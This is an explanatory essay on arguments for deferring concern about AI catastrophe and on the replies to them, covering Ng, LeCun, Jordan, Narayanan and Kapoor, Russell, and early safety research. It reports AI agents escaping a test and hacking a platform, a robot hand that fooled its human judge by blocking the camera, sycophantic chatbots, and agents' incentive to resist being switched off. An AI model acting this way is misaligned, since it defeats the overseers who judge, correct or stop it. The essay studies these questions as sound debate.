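# "AI is not yet a threat": the arguments for deferring concern about AI risk, and the replies

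## What the claim says, and who has made it

"AI is not yet a threat" is a common position in public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). People who hold it accept that AI might one day cause a large-scale disaster, but do not expect this soon. Most of them also think researchers and governments should focus on something else in the meantime. Their opponents think work on AI risk is already urgent. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is trying to build machines far smarter than people and that nobody knows how to do so safely.

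*Catastrophic risk* is the chance that AI causes very large and hard-to-reverse harm, up to human extinction. The UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), set the threshold for catastrophe at roughly 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion in damage, and treated an "existential" threat to human life worldwide separately. The level of harm that counts as catastrophic affects any claim about timing, because a person can expect a catastrophe of the committee's size within years and still doubt that an existential one will happen for decades.

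*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Definitions vary, and *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, uses a demanding one, which requires performance at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any person at nearly all such tasks. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. It is best given as a spread of probabilities over years, because single dates hide disagreement. The White House report put AGI at least decades away, while a footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away.

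Any argument that work on catastrophic risk, or rules against it, should wait until later is a *deferral argument*.

### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence "AI is not yet a threat" can mean at least five things. Speakers often mean several of them at once, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

1. Present systems cannot cause a catastrophe. This concerns machines that already exist, so tests and incidents can go some way towards settling it. Mark Molyneux, an executive at the software company Commvault, makes a version of it in ITPro's *AI risk decoded*: an AI agent cannot simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon, because physical barriers stand between producing an instruction and carrying it out.
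2. Systems that could cause one are far off. This is a claim about timelines, and no test of a present system can refute it directly.
3. Nobody can do anything useful about it now. Dangerous systems may look nothing like today's, in which case early work would miss its target. That could be true even if the danger were close.
4. There will be warning, and time to respond. A *warning sign* is an observable event that would show danger to be near while people can still act. The claim is as much about institutions as about machines, since somebody has to notice the sign, believe it and move fast enough.
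5. Other problems come first. The usual candidates are *present harms*, meaning damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as fraud, deepfakes, discrimination and lost jobs. This is a ranking, and a person could defend it even for a danger only a few years away.

### The missing premise

Suppose a house has a cracked roof in a dry August, and the autumn rains are ten weeks off. No water is coming in, but whether the owner can leave the roof alone for now depends on how soon it can be repaired. If roofers can come within a week and finish in another, she has two months to spare. If every roofer in town has a twelve-week waiting list, she is already late, even though the weather is just as dry.

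"The danger is not here" does not by itself imply "we need not act". That conclusion also requires that preparation take less time than remains. *Preparation time* is the number of years people need, once they begin serious work, to develop adequate protection and put it in place. If the danger is T years away and preparation time is P years, a delay of d years is safe only if P < T − d. Evidence that T is large does not show how large P is. Yampolskiy (2021) makes this point in *AI Risk Skepticism* against people who think superintelligence is centuries away, arguing that the safety methods might take even longer.

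Nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive or how long protection will take to build, so the comparison is between two probability distributions. If there is a 10% chance that dangerous systems arrive within ten years, and protection takes twelve years to build, then there is at least a 10% chance that protection will come too late, even if work starts today. This is true even if the most likely arrival date is several decades away.

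The five claims bear on this inequality in different ways. If present systems cannot cause a catastrophe, it follows only that T is greater than zero. A far-off date makes T large, but this supports waiting only if there are also grounds to think P is smaller. If nobody can do useful work yet, early effort would not bring protection any closer, so nothing is lost by skipping it. The claim that there will be warning is a forecast that some sign will appear, and that people will act on it, while T still exceeds P. The claim that other problems should come first does not affect the inequality. It concerns what would be given up by starting early, so someone who makes it can admit that waiting is a gamble and still think it a good one.

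### Denial, hopelessness and what exactly to put off

People who think AI can never be dangerous will give much the same advice this year as people who think it is not dangerous yet, so listeners easily confuse them. But someone who only defers concern should, at least in principle, be able to name a year, a capability or an incident after which their advice would change, while someone who denies the danger altogether has no such point. The science writer Philip Ball comes close to denial in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which treats extinction by AI as a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public.

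Hopelessness about AI safety also differs from deferring concern. Yampolskiy reserves the phrase "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts the danger but doubts that anyone can make AI safe, in theory or at least in practice. Such a person might campaign to stop AI development or might give up, but would have no reason to wait for a better time to start safety work.

The case for deferral also has to specify what to defer, since people can put off concern, research or regulation while pressing ahead with the others. Someone with a long timeline may still want research to start early, because research is slow and costs little compared with the industry it studies. But regulation binds companies as soon as it takes effect, and a rule written too soon may fit the technology badly. The Lords committee used the history of the motor car to illustrate the risks of regulating too early and too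 late. The Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of the new vehicles with a flag, a rule that became outdated. Seatbelts had been invented by 1885, but British drivers did not have to wear them until 1983.

### Who has said it, and when

Some AI researchers have long been publicly sceptical about AI risk. In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the field's main American scientific association, gathered a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control.

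The best-known individual statement came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He made four of the five claims in that short interview: he saw no realistic path from the software of the day to anything malign, put the danger hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, said of it "I don't know how to productively work on that", and named lost jobs as the bigger worry. He did not mention the fifth, about warning signs, and had little need to if the danger was centuries away.

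Ng deferred only his own concern. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he told a San Francisco conference the following year, "I don't object to people starting committees to study this", though he did not want to sit on one. He expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years and was ready to discuss government action immediately, including a basic income or payments to people who study.

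By then there were two camps. Baum (2016) described one group of experts who wanted immediate action because the possible catastrophe was so large, even if the machines were decades or centuries away, and another who dismissed the fear as speculative and premature. Two official documents published that autumn tended to support waiting.

In September 2016, a panel of seventeen convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, and chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The panel reported "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. This argument defers concern by combining a claim about present systems with a claim about timelines. Two pages later, the panel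 doubted that superhuman robots were even possible, which is closer to denial. Members also feared that public suspicion could slow AI's development or drive it underground, and so hold back safety research.

The panel's description of the technology is out of date. The panel found no "general purpose" AI and wrote that each application took years of specialised research and careful construction. By 2026 the dispute was about what TVW describes as increasingly powerful general-purpose systems, so anyone who wants to reuse the panel's conclusion now needs new reasons for it.

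On 12 October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch, gave the clearest official statement of the position when it wrote that long-term worries about "super-intelligent General AI should have little impact on current policy". The covering letter to its report said that machine intelligence as broad as a human's was very unlikely within 20 years. The council's main argument, which did not depend on that forecast, was that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It reasoned that working on existing security, privacy and safety problems was the best way to build the capacity to deal with larger ones.

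If that is right, the missing premise matters much less, because preparation is already under way under another name. It is right only to the extent that the two kinds of work overlap, and the council asserted the overlap more than it showed it. The council also recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and ways to manage them, so it deferred policy aimed at superintelligence but not the research. Eight days later MIRI, which was on the other side of the debate, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

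The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported in February 2024, after chatbots had arrived. It took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and looked mainly at the next three years. It judged catastrophes of the size it had defined unlikely in that period, though not impossible. It thought existential risks were almost certain not to appear within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It said concerns about them were "exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities", and that the government had moved too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety.

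The evidence behind the ten-year judgement was mixed. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that such models were not on the direct path to superintelligence, but could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to develop what was missing. The committee also cited surveys that gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level intelligence by 2035. "Highly likely not" fairly describes a chance of that size, but whether it is low enough to justify waiting depends, again, on how long preparation would take.

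Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the signs of an approaching pandemic were well understood but that nobody had spelled out the equivalent for AI catastrophes. The members called this an "intelligence blind spot" and, unlike most people who want to wait, wanted a published set of indicators as an immediate priority. Although they deferred concern about extinction, they used the same document to ask for regulation, including mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, and they thought it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms.

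In the autumn of 2026 the position resurfaced in response to a burst of alarm within the AI industry, which Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and his former employer, OpenAI, were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a lead safety researcher at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading laboratories to pace their work. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill one another.

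Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, answered Coxon within two days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) denied that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, insisted that it was already doing harm, and argued that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. His denial extends only to 2030, whereas Ng spoke of centuries, the White House of decades and the Lords of ten years. This suggests that the period considered safe has been shrinking, but the comparison is loose because the four statements concern different events and Marcus was answering a date that someone else had picked.

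Others argue that different AI problems matter more. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, added that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of the matter. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, complained that talk of doom was taking all the attention from immediate threats. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown and considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger.

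Some people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe still want rules for it. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in the Breakthrough Journal, dismisses "p(doom)", the probability that a person assigns to an AI catastrophe, and finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. It still calls on developers and governments to account for the real risks, arguing that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. President Donald Trump, by contrast, has signed orders to limit regulation by individual states and has chosen a voluntary scheme in which intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. That puts off binding federal rules, but the reason he stresses, the race with China, would apply however near the danger was.

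## The view that present AI is too limited and human-level AI far off

Two of the five claims in "AI is not yet a threat" are about the technology itself, namely that present systems cannot cause a catastrophe and that systems that could are far off. Researchers defend these claims for different reasons. Yann LeCun thinks the industry is pursuing the wrong kind of AI. Michael I. Jordan thinks the AI people fear is fictional. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society adopts new technology slowly regardless of what it can do, so their argument would still hold if a breakthrough proved LeCun wrong.

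### Yann LeCun: language models lack a model of the world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe, but LeCun, who left Meta and founded AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Nor was he troubled by the year's incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which he blames on poor design.

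LeCun's reasons start from how a large language model works. It generates text by predicting which word is most likely to come next, using patterns from its vast training data. In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, Nam (2026) reports on a meeting in Seoul on 12 October where LeCun granted that this method works very well when one step follows predictably from the last, as in code and mathematics. But LeCun argued that events in the physical world are mostly much harder to predict than the next word of a text.

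As evidence he named two machines that nobody has managed to build: a robot that can do what a ten-year-old does without any training, and a fully autonomous ("level five") car, although any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice. He concluded that there is "a huge gap to fill" between systems that understand language and systems that understand the world, and that language turned out to be the easy part. People overlook the gap because they mistake fluency for intelligence. Language models "fool us into thinking they are smart", he told an audience in April, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

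According to LeCun, these systems lack a *world model*, which predicts how the present state of the world would change if the system took a given action. A child uses one when she thinks about pulling a tablecloth and realizes that the glasses on it would fall. He holds that any system that acts in the physical or digital world needs this ability, because otherwise nobody can ensure that it will act safely or finish the task.

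He does not expect larger language models to acquire it. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble recounts that when asked whether present models would lead to human-level intelligence, he answered "Absolutely no". (Gamble's firm has invested in AMI Labs, the company LeCun is building on this view.) He is developing an alternative called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), a French report of a lecture he gave in Paris in September, explains that a language model learns which word follows which, while a JEPA system builds an internal representation of its surroundings and tries to anticipate how they will change.

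LeCun said in Seoul that AI develops gradually, in many fields at once, so a machine with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over people. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) also quotes him as saying that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated.

The argument is weakest in its exception for mathematics and software. Hospitals, banks and power companies run on software, so a system that is very good at code can do them great damage even if it is poor at nearly everything else, including understanding the physical world. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) called offensive hacking an urgent risk because its unusual properties allow agents to carry it out autonomously. LeCun may be right that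 such agents are nowhere near human-level intelligence, but that does not show they are harmless.

LeCun's point about safe action also supports concern about present AI. If nobody can ensure that a system without a world model will act safely, nobody can ensure it for the agents that companies already run on language models. LeCun would answer that good engineering can contain them. Perhaps it can, but then safety depends on the companies' care and no longer on the machines' limits.

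Another reply is that researchers' confident predictions about which methods would lead to intelligent machines have a poor record. Most of the field sidelined neural networks for decades, including the kind LeCun pioneered for recognising images. The Stanford panel's picture of AI in 2016 was out of date within a decade. LeCun can use the same history, since it shows that a field can crowd around one fashionable idea and neglect a better one. Early optimists did no better. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, hoped for significant progress from ten men working for two months. This record supports wide uncertainty in both directions about when human-level AI will arrive, more than any particular date.

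Even if LeCun's whole argument about architecture is right, it implies a shorter delay than one might expect. Fortune (2025) reported his earlier estimate that world models may take about a decade to mature. He is not the only one working on them. By June 2026, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, and other entrepreneurs were attracting investors to world models, according to Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). A missing ingredient delays human-level AI only until somebody finds it. If T is about ten years, waiting is safe only if preparation takes well under ten, and the architecture of language models has no bearing on how long preparation takes.

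### Michael I. Jordan: a science-fiction term

Michael I. Jordan, a professor emeritus at Berkeley and one of the founders of modern machine learning, now studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon at Inria, France's national institute for digital research. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the newspaper Libération, Cerf (2026) suggested to him that he considered the concept of superintelligence absurd. "Not absurd," he answered, "but let's say it's a science-fiction term." He does not mind people discussing far-fetched ideas from time to time, but he objects when such ideas dominate public debate, which he thinks harms technological development, young people and the outlook of whole countries.

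The case for superintelligence that he rejects is Hinton's, which he reconstructs as a chain:

1. Scientists have figured out how the brain works.
2. Engineers can reproduce it in silicon.
3. They can then copy the result as many times as they want.
4. Combining what all the copies learn produces a kind of exponential growth, and so superintelligence.

"None of the steps in this argument is credible," he told Cerf. The objection has force even for someone who rejects none of the steps outright, because the argument needs all four to be true. If each had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 6%. People who find every step plausible can easily overestimate that chance.

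In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Rohilla Shalizi give a historical version of Jordan's complaint. They trace the debate to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in the 1990s urged readers to prepare for a "Singularity" in which AI would quickly go from human-level to superintelligent and have goals of its own. They call it a scandal that this dream still shapes discussion.

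But an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true, and some of the four steps are less doubtful than others. The third is ordinary practice, because a trained model is a computer file, and companies already run hundreds of agents at once. Part of the fourth also exists. Project Tapestry, an international effort that LeCun advises, uses *federated learning*, in which a model learns from data that stays in different countries or companies. This is far from exponential growth, but it shows that engineers can combine what is learned in separate places.

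The first step may be unnecessary. People built language models without understanding how the brain works, so someone who agrees with Jordan that neuroscience is far from that understanding can still expect machines to overtake people by another route. Removing steps one and two shortens the chain and makes its conclusion more probable. The remaining dispute is whether many copies working together would improve fast and without limit, and Jordan's remark about Hinton gives no reason to think they would not.

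### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the most developed case for calm, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question in the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

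*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes stages of technological change that people tend to conflate. *Invention* is developing new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* is developing products that use them. *Adoption* is the decision to use such a product, and *diffusion* is its gradual spread through the economy. Narayanan's slides on the paper give an example: researchers develop language models, a company builds a code editor on top of them, individuals start making simple apps with the editor, and eventually people may have software tailored to each of them. Progress at one stage does not guarantee progress at the next, and different factors limit the speed of each.

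Some proponents of this view doubt that the large number of AI papers reflects rapid invention. They cite an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have a harder time gaining influence in fields that publish more. One design, the transformer, has dominated AI for most of a decade.

Innovation slows down wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but it took over two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the previous version had performed well. LeCun instead takes the missing level-five car as proof that AI does not understand the world, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the consequences of errors would have slowed the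 work anyway. In January 2026 Narayanan also called Moravec's paradox, the old observation that machines do badly at what people find easy, "neither true nor useful", in an essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *The newsletter at a glance*. LeCun's comparison with a ten-year-old relies on much the same observation.

High test scores do not show that AI is close to human level. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recall of subject matter, which language models do well. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement, and there is no answer sheet to mark it against.

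Adoption is the slowest stage, and the main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos had made no visible difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. The paper gives little weight to the statistic that 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years, against 20% for personal computers within three, because a PC was expensive while a chatbot may be free, and because the figure does not count hours of use.

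Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's dangers, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it and much less while companies develop it. They conclude that their case holds however fast AI methods improve. If they are right about this, the release of a new model, however capable, could not by itself refute their case.

Narayanan and Kapoor also ask how much power AI will have, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, rather than how intelligent it will become. They accept that its capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they concentrate on *alignment*, making AI act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that power. They doubt that AI can become meaningfully more intelligent than people who use AI. They therefore predict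 that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recommend a policy of *resilience*, which means preparing institutions to notice and absorb harms that nobody foresaw. They argue for it partly from the record of forecasts. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026. They found it eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he conceded. Most observers did not foresee the harm done by chatbots that flatter their users, and the wave of AI election manipulation that many people had predicted did not arrive. If effects are this hard to foresee, a policy that tries to prevent them all in advance will often aim at the wrong ones. Drastic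 measures against superintelligence would also do damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology, whereas more resilient institutions would be useful either way.

The best reply is that slow adoption restrains only those who have to wait for adopters. A company that develops AI can use its own agents the day it finishes training them, without finding customers, persuading a cautious hospital board or rebuilding a factory. If agents can do harm while their developer is still testing them, the delay between invention and widespread use offers no protection. The need for reliability also slows some uses of AI more than others. A criminal who sends out thousands of attacks can use a system that fails nineteen times in twenty, whereas a car maker cannot tolerate one that fails one time in twenty.

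Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and decline to attach probabilities to it. The median may be good enough for planning an economy, but the earliest tenth of the possible dates matters more when deciding whether to put off protection.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

In their restatement of September 2025, they maintained that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, in laws, organisations and the physical world, and redesigning the system cannot remove them. Narayanan was more guarded in July 2026, when he told a conference of machine-learning researchers in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He still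 denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Kapoor and Narayanan made their larger revision after that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. In September they admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also admitted that they had underrated how uneven AI's abilities are, and so had not seen how fast it might improve in a single field such as hacking. In the first admission, they largely concede the reply about developers' own agents. The point about unevenness also applies to LeCun, because progress that is gradual on average can still be abrupt in the one field where it does harm.

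They have kept most of the framework. They still prefer defences against specific risks, including biological and military ones, to a general fear of rogue machines, and they would put additional money into controlling agents before aligning them. But they now want laws that make companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how those companies govern themselves, partly to slow frontier development. They also call for urgent action on hacking, while admitting that they cannot yet be certain attackers will gain the advantage, so on this danger, at least, they no longer argue for deferral.

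### "Not yet" and "probably never"

LeCun thinks human-level AI will come, but not yet. At a summit in India in February, he said that an entity surpassing human intelligence "will happen at some point", according to a garbled quotation in Panda (2026), *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. He comes close to saying that AI will never seize control, an idea he called science fiction in Seoul. So he will presumably still not be worried when human-level machines arrive. Only people who expect such machines to be dangerous can use his argument about architecture as a reason to wait, and they have to estimate for themselves how long protection takes.

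Jordan is closer to "probably never" throughout. He attaches no year to superintelligence, so he gives no value of T to compare with preparation time. A listener who finds him persuasive but sees, say, a 5% chance that he is wrong still has to ask what would happen in that case, how soon it would happen, and whether there is enough time to prepare.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. On timing, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They say they don't know what will follow, and compare themselves to observers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for factories but not for computers. They would put off planning for what follows until the economic transformation has arrived, when people "will be able to better anticipate and prepare". That plan works only if the later stage develops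 slowly enough to leave time to prepare.

Neither wants everyone else to wait. Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people were researching them. He has also named the development that would overturn his view, and the two are checking for signs of it. In August 2026 they published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

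## The view that acting now is wasted or harmful

A person who expects dangerous AI within twenty years can still advise against working on the risk today, because they think nothing people do today would help. This claim is about preparation, so it could be true even if LeCun, Jordan, Narayanan and Kapoor were all wrong about the technology. Some critics also argue that acting early does damage. They mostly call early research wasteful and early regulation harmful.

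### Mars, jet engines and airbags

People who quote Ng on overpopulation on Mars usually leave out the rest of his remarks, which appear in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for "unfriendly AI"). Ng imagined a colonised Mars centuries from now, polluted and with people dying, and a critic asking how anyone could fail to care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". The analogy therefore allows that the problem could be real, but assumes that no work done before anyone arrives could help the people who will live there.

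Ng, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, gave a shorter version: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He wrote that nearly all the value of deep learning at the time came from systems that learned from labelled examples. He added that researchers all hoped for a breakthrough but none could predict when one would come. This is hard to reconcile with "hundreds of years", because an unpredictable breakthrough could come early.

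Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that Ng's Mars analogy is false. He argued that it is reassuring partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. Researchers, however, were already devoting huge resources to ever more capable AI and very little thought to what would happen if they succeeded. He compared this to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat once they arrived.

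Russell's version shows that somebody needs to do the work, but it does not quite show that anybody can do it yet, which was Ng's point. Engineers can design life support before anyone has chosen a rocket, because what travellers need to breathe does not depend on how they get there. The disagreement is over whether AI safety also contains problems that people can work on before they know how the technology will be built. Russell thought it did. His example was that AI researchers give machines fixed objectives, which people can never specify completely, and he wanted to replace that whole approach.

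He also asked whether anyone would wait until 2068 to prepare for an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would, because we couldn't know in advance how long a defence would take. The comparison is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do, because nobody can measure a future AI the way astronomers could measure an asteroid's path.

LeCun's analogy is more about design than about how far off smarter-than-human AI is. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had co-led safety research, and wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes LeCun's reply that people would first need "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He says a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and some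 ability to reason and plan.

He went on to compare Leike to someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Business Process Incubator's *Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that making such aircraft safe would have been difficult before anyone had invented the turbojet or crossed the Atlantic non-stop. Alcock and Brown had in fact made that crossing in 1919, but the turbojet was still over a decade away. Jets later became very safe through decades of careful engineering. His premise is that safety work cannot come before the design.

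LeCun's comparison with jet airliners is partly right. Nobody in 1925 could have found the weak points of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, which entered service in 1952. After two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, investigators had to recover wreckage from the sea and test a fuselage in a water tank before they could attribute the crashes to metal fatigue. Later jets were safer because of what they learned. But people can learn this way only if they survive the failures and can stop using the technology. LeCun assumes that both will be true of AI failures, while people who fear losing control of AI think the worst failure might not allow either. LeCun's "decades" also implies a long preparation time.

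Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a similar argument in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), with more detail about what researchers lack. He expected AGI to arrive eventually but thought it required so many breakthroughs that nobody could yet work productively on its dangers. His position could be compared to saying that nobody can design an airbag before there are cars, since the designer has to know how fast the vehicle travels, where the passenger sits and how a sensor can recognise a crash. He had also found deep learning more brittle than he expected. When he tried to replicate published results, they often depended on a whole set of parameters being in just the right range.

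Littman also ruled out the possibility that existing methods could produce AGI without new discoveries about intelligence. When his interviewer asked what people should work on if existing methods were enough, he found the scenario hard to imagine, but guessed that loss of control would still not be among the most urgent problems. But if systems like today's can lead to AGI, the technology that needs to be made safe already exists. The jet and airbag analogies therefore work only for someone who, like LeCun, expects the dangerous machine to have a different design.

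Even then, they apply to only some protective devices. An airbag depends on the details of the car, but a seatbelt, which the Lords committee dated to 1885, holds a person in the seat whatever engine the vehicle has.

### What became of early safety research

This view can now be tested against past work. In June 2017, Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Leike (then at DeepMind) and four colleagues published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They used three steps to teach a machine a goal that nobody could write down as a formula.

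1. The system tries things out, and a person watches pairs of short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one in each pair.
2. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict the person's choices. It gives every moment of a clip a score. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).
3. The system then practises on its own and learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly.

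A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The method also worked on several Atari games.

None of these systems was a language model. The transformer, the design used by today's language models, was made public that same month. In 2019 OpenAI researchers applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model, by having people compare passages of text instead of video clips. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, and raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in much the same way, and other companies adopted the method for their own chatbots.

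So a very small group of people working on safety developed a method on one kind of machine, and five years later it was shaping the behaviour of a very different one. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 paper, who said in July of that year that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due within weeks.

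A sceptic can answer that learning from preferences was never really safety work. It made chatbots far more useful, so some company would have developed it for profit, and researchers had tried related ideas before 2017. It may also have hastened the danger by making the technology easier to sell. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he still stood behind the work and was not persuaded by arguments that it had done more harm than good, but we can't test what would have happened without him.

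Littman gave his interview a few weeks after the 2017 paper appeared. He called getting better at specifying what people care about "a great research problem", which he was working on himself. He expected the work to be useful with the machines of the day but not for long-term safety, because nobody knew what AGI would look like. His expectation that it would be useful has held up well. Whether it will help with long-term safety is still open, and the method's failures give his doubts some support. OpenAI's own 2017 announcement described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judge to be grasping it. Chatbots that flatter their users are a later case of the same fault, since people tend to prefer answers that please them.

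Over the same years MIRI instead studied the mathematical theory of idealised agents. An idealised agent has a precisely stated goal, written as a *utility function* that gives every outcome a score, and it always takes the action with the highest expected score. MIRI's researchers hoped that understanding such agents thoroughly would show them what a safe one would have to be like. They asked how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, how it could trust a successor cleverer than itself, and how to make it accept being switched off.

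Switching an AI off is harder than it sounds. An agent that scores nothing once it is off has a reason to stop people from pressing its off switch. If its designers offset this by rewarding it for being shut down, it may have a reason to press the switch itself. In 2015 MIRI researchers and a colleague examined a way to balance the two incentives exactly, and found that it still gave the agent no good reason to keep the switch working.

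In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI made further progress on reasoning about unsettled mathematics with the *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. They proved that no reasonably fast betting strategy could make unlimited profits from those probabilities while risking only a limited loss. But the procedure needs far too much computation to be practical, and it has no known role in how companies train language models. A language model has no utility function that an engineer can read or edit, so most of the theory does not apply to it.

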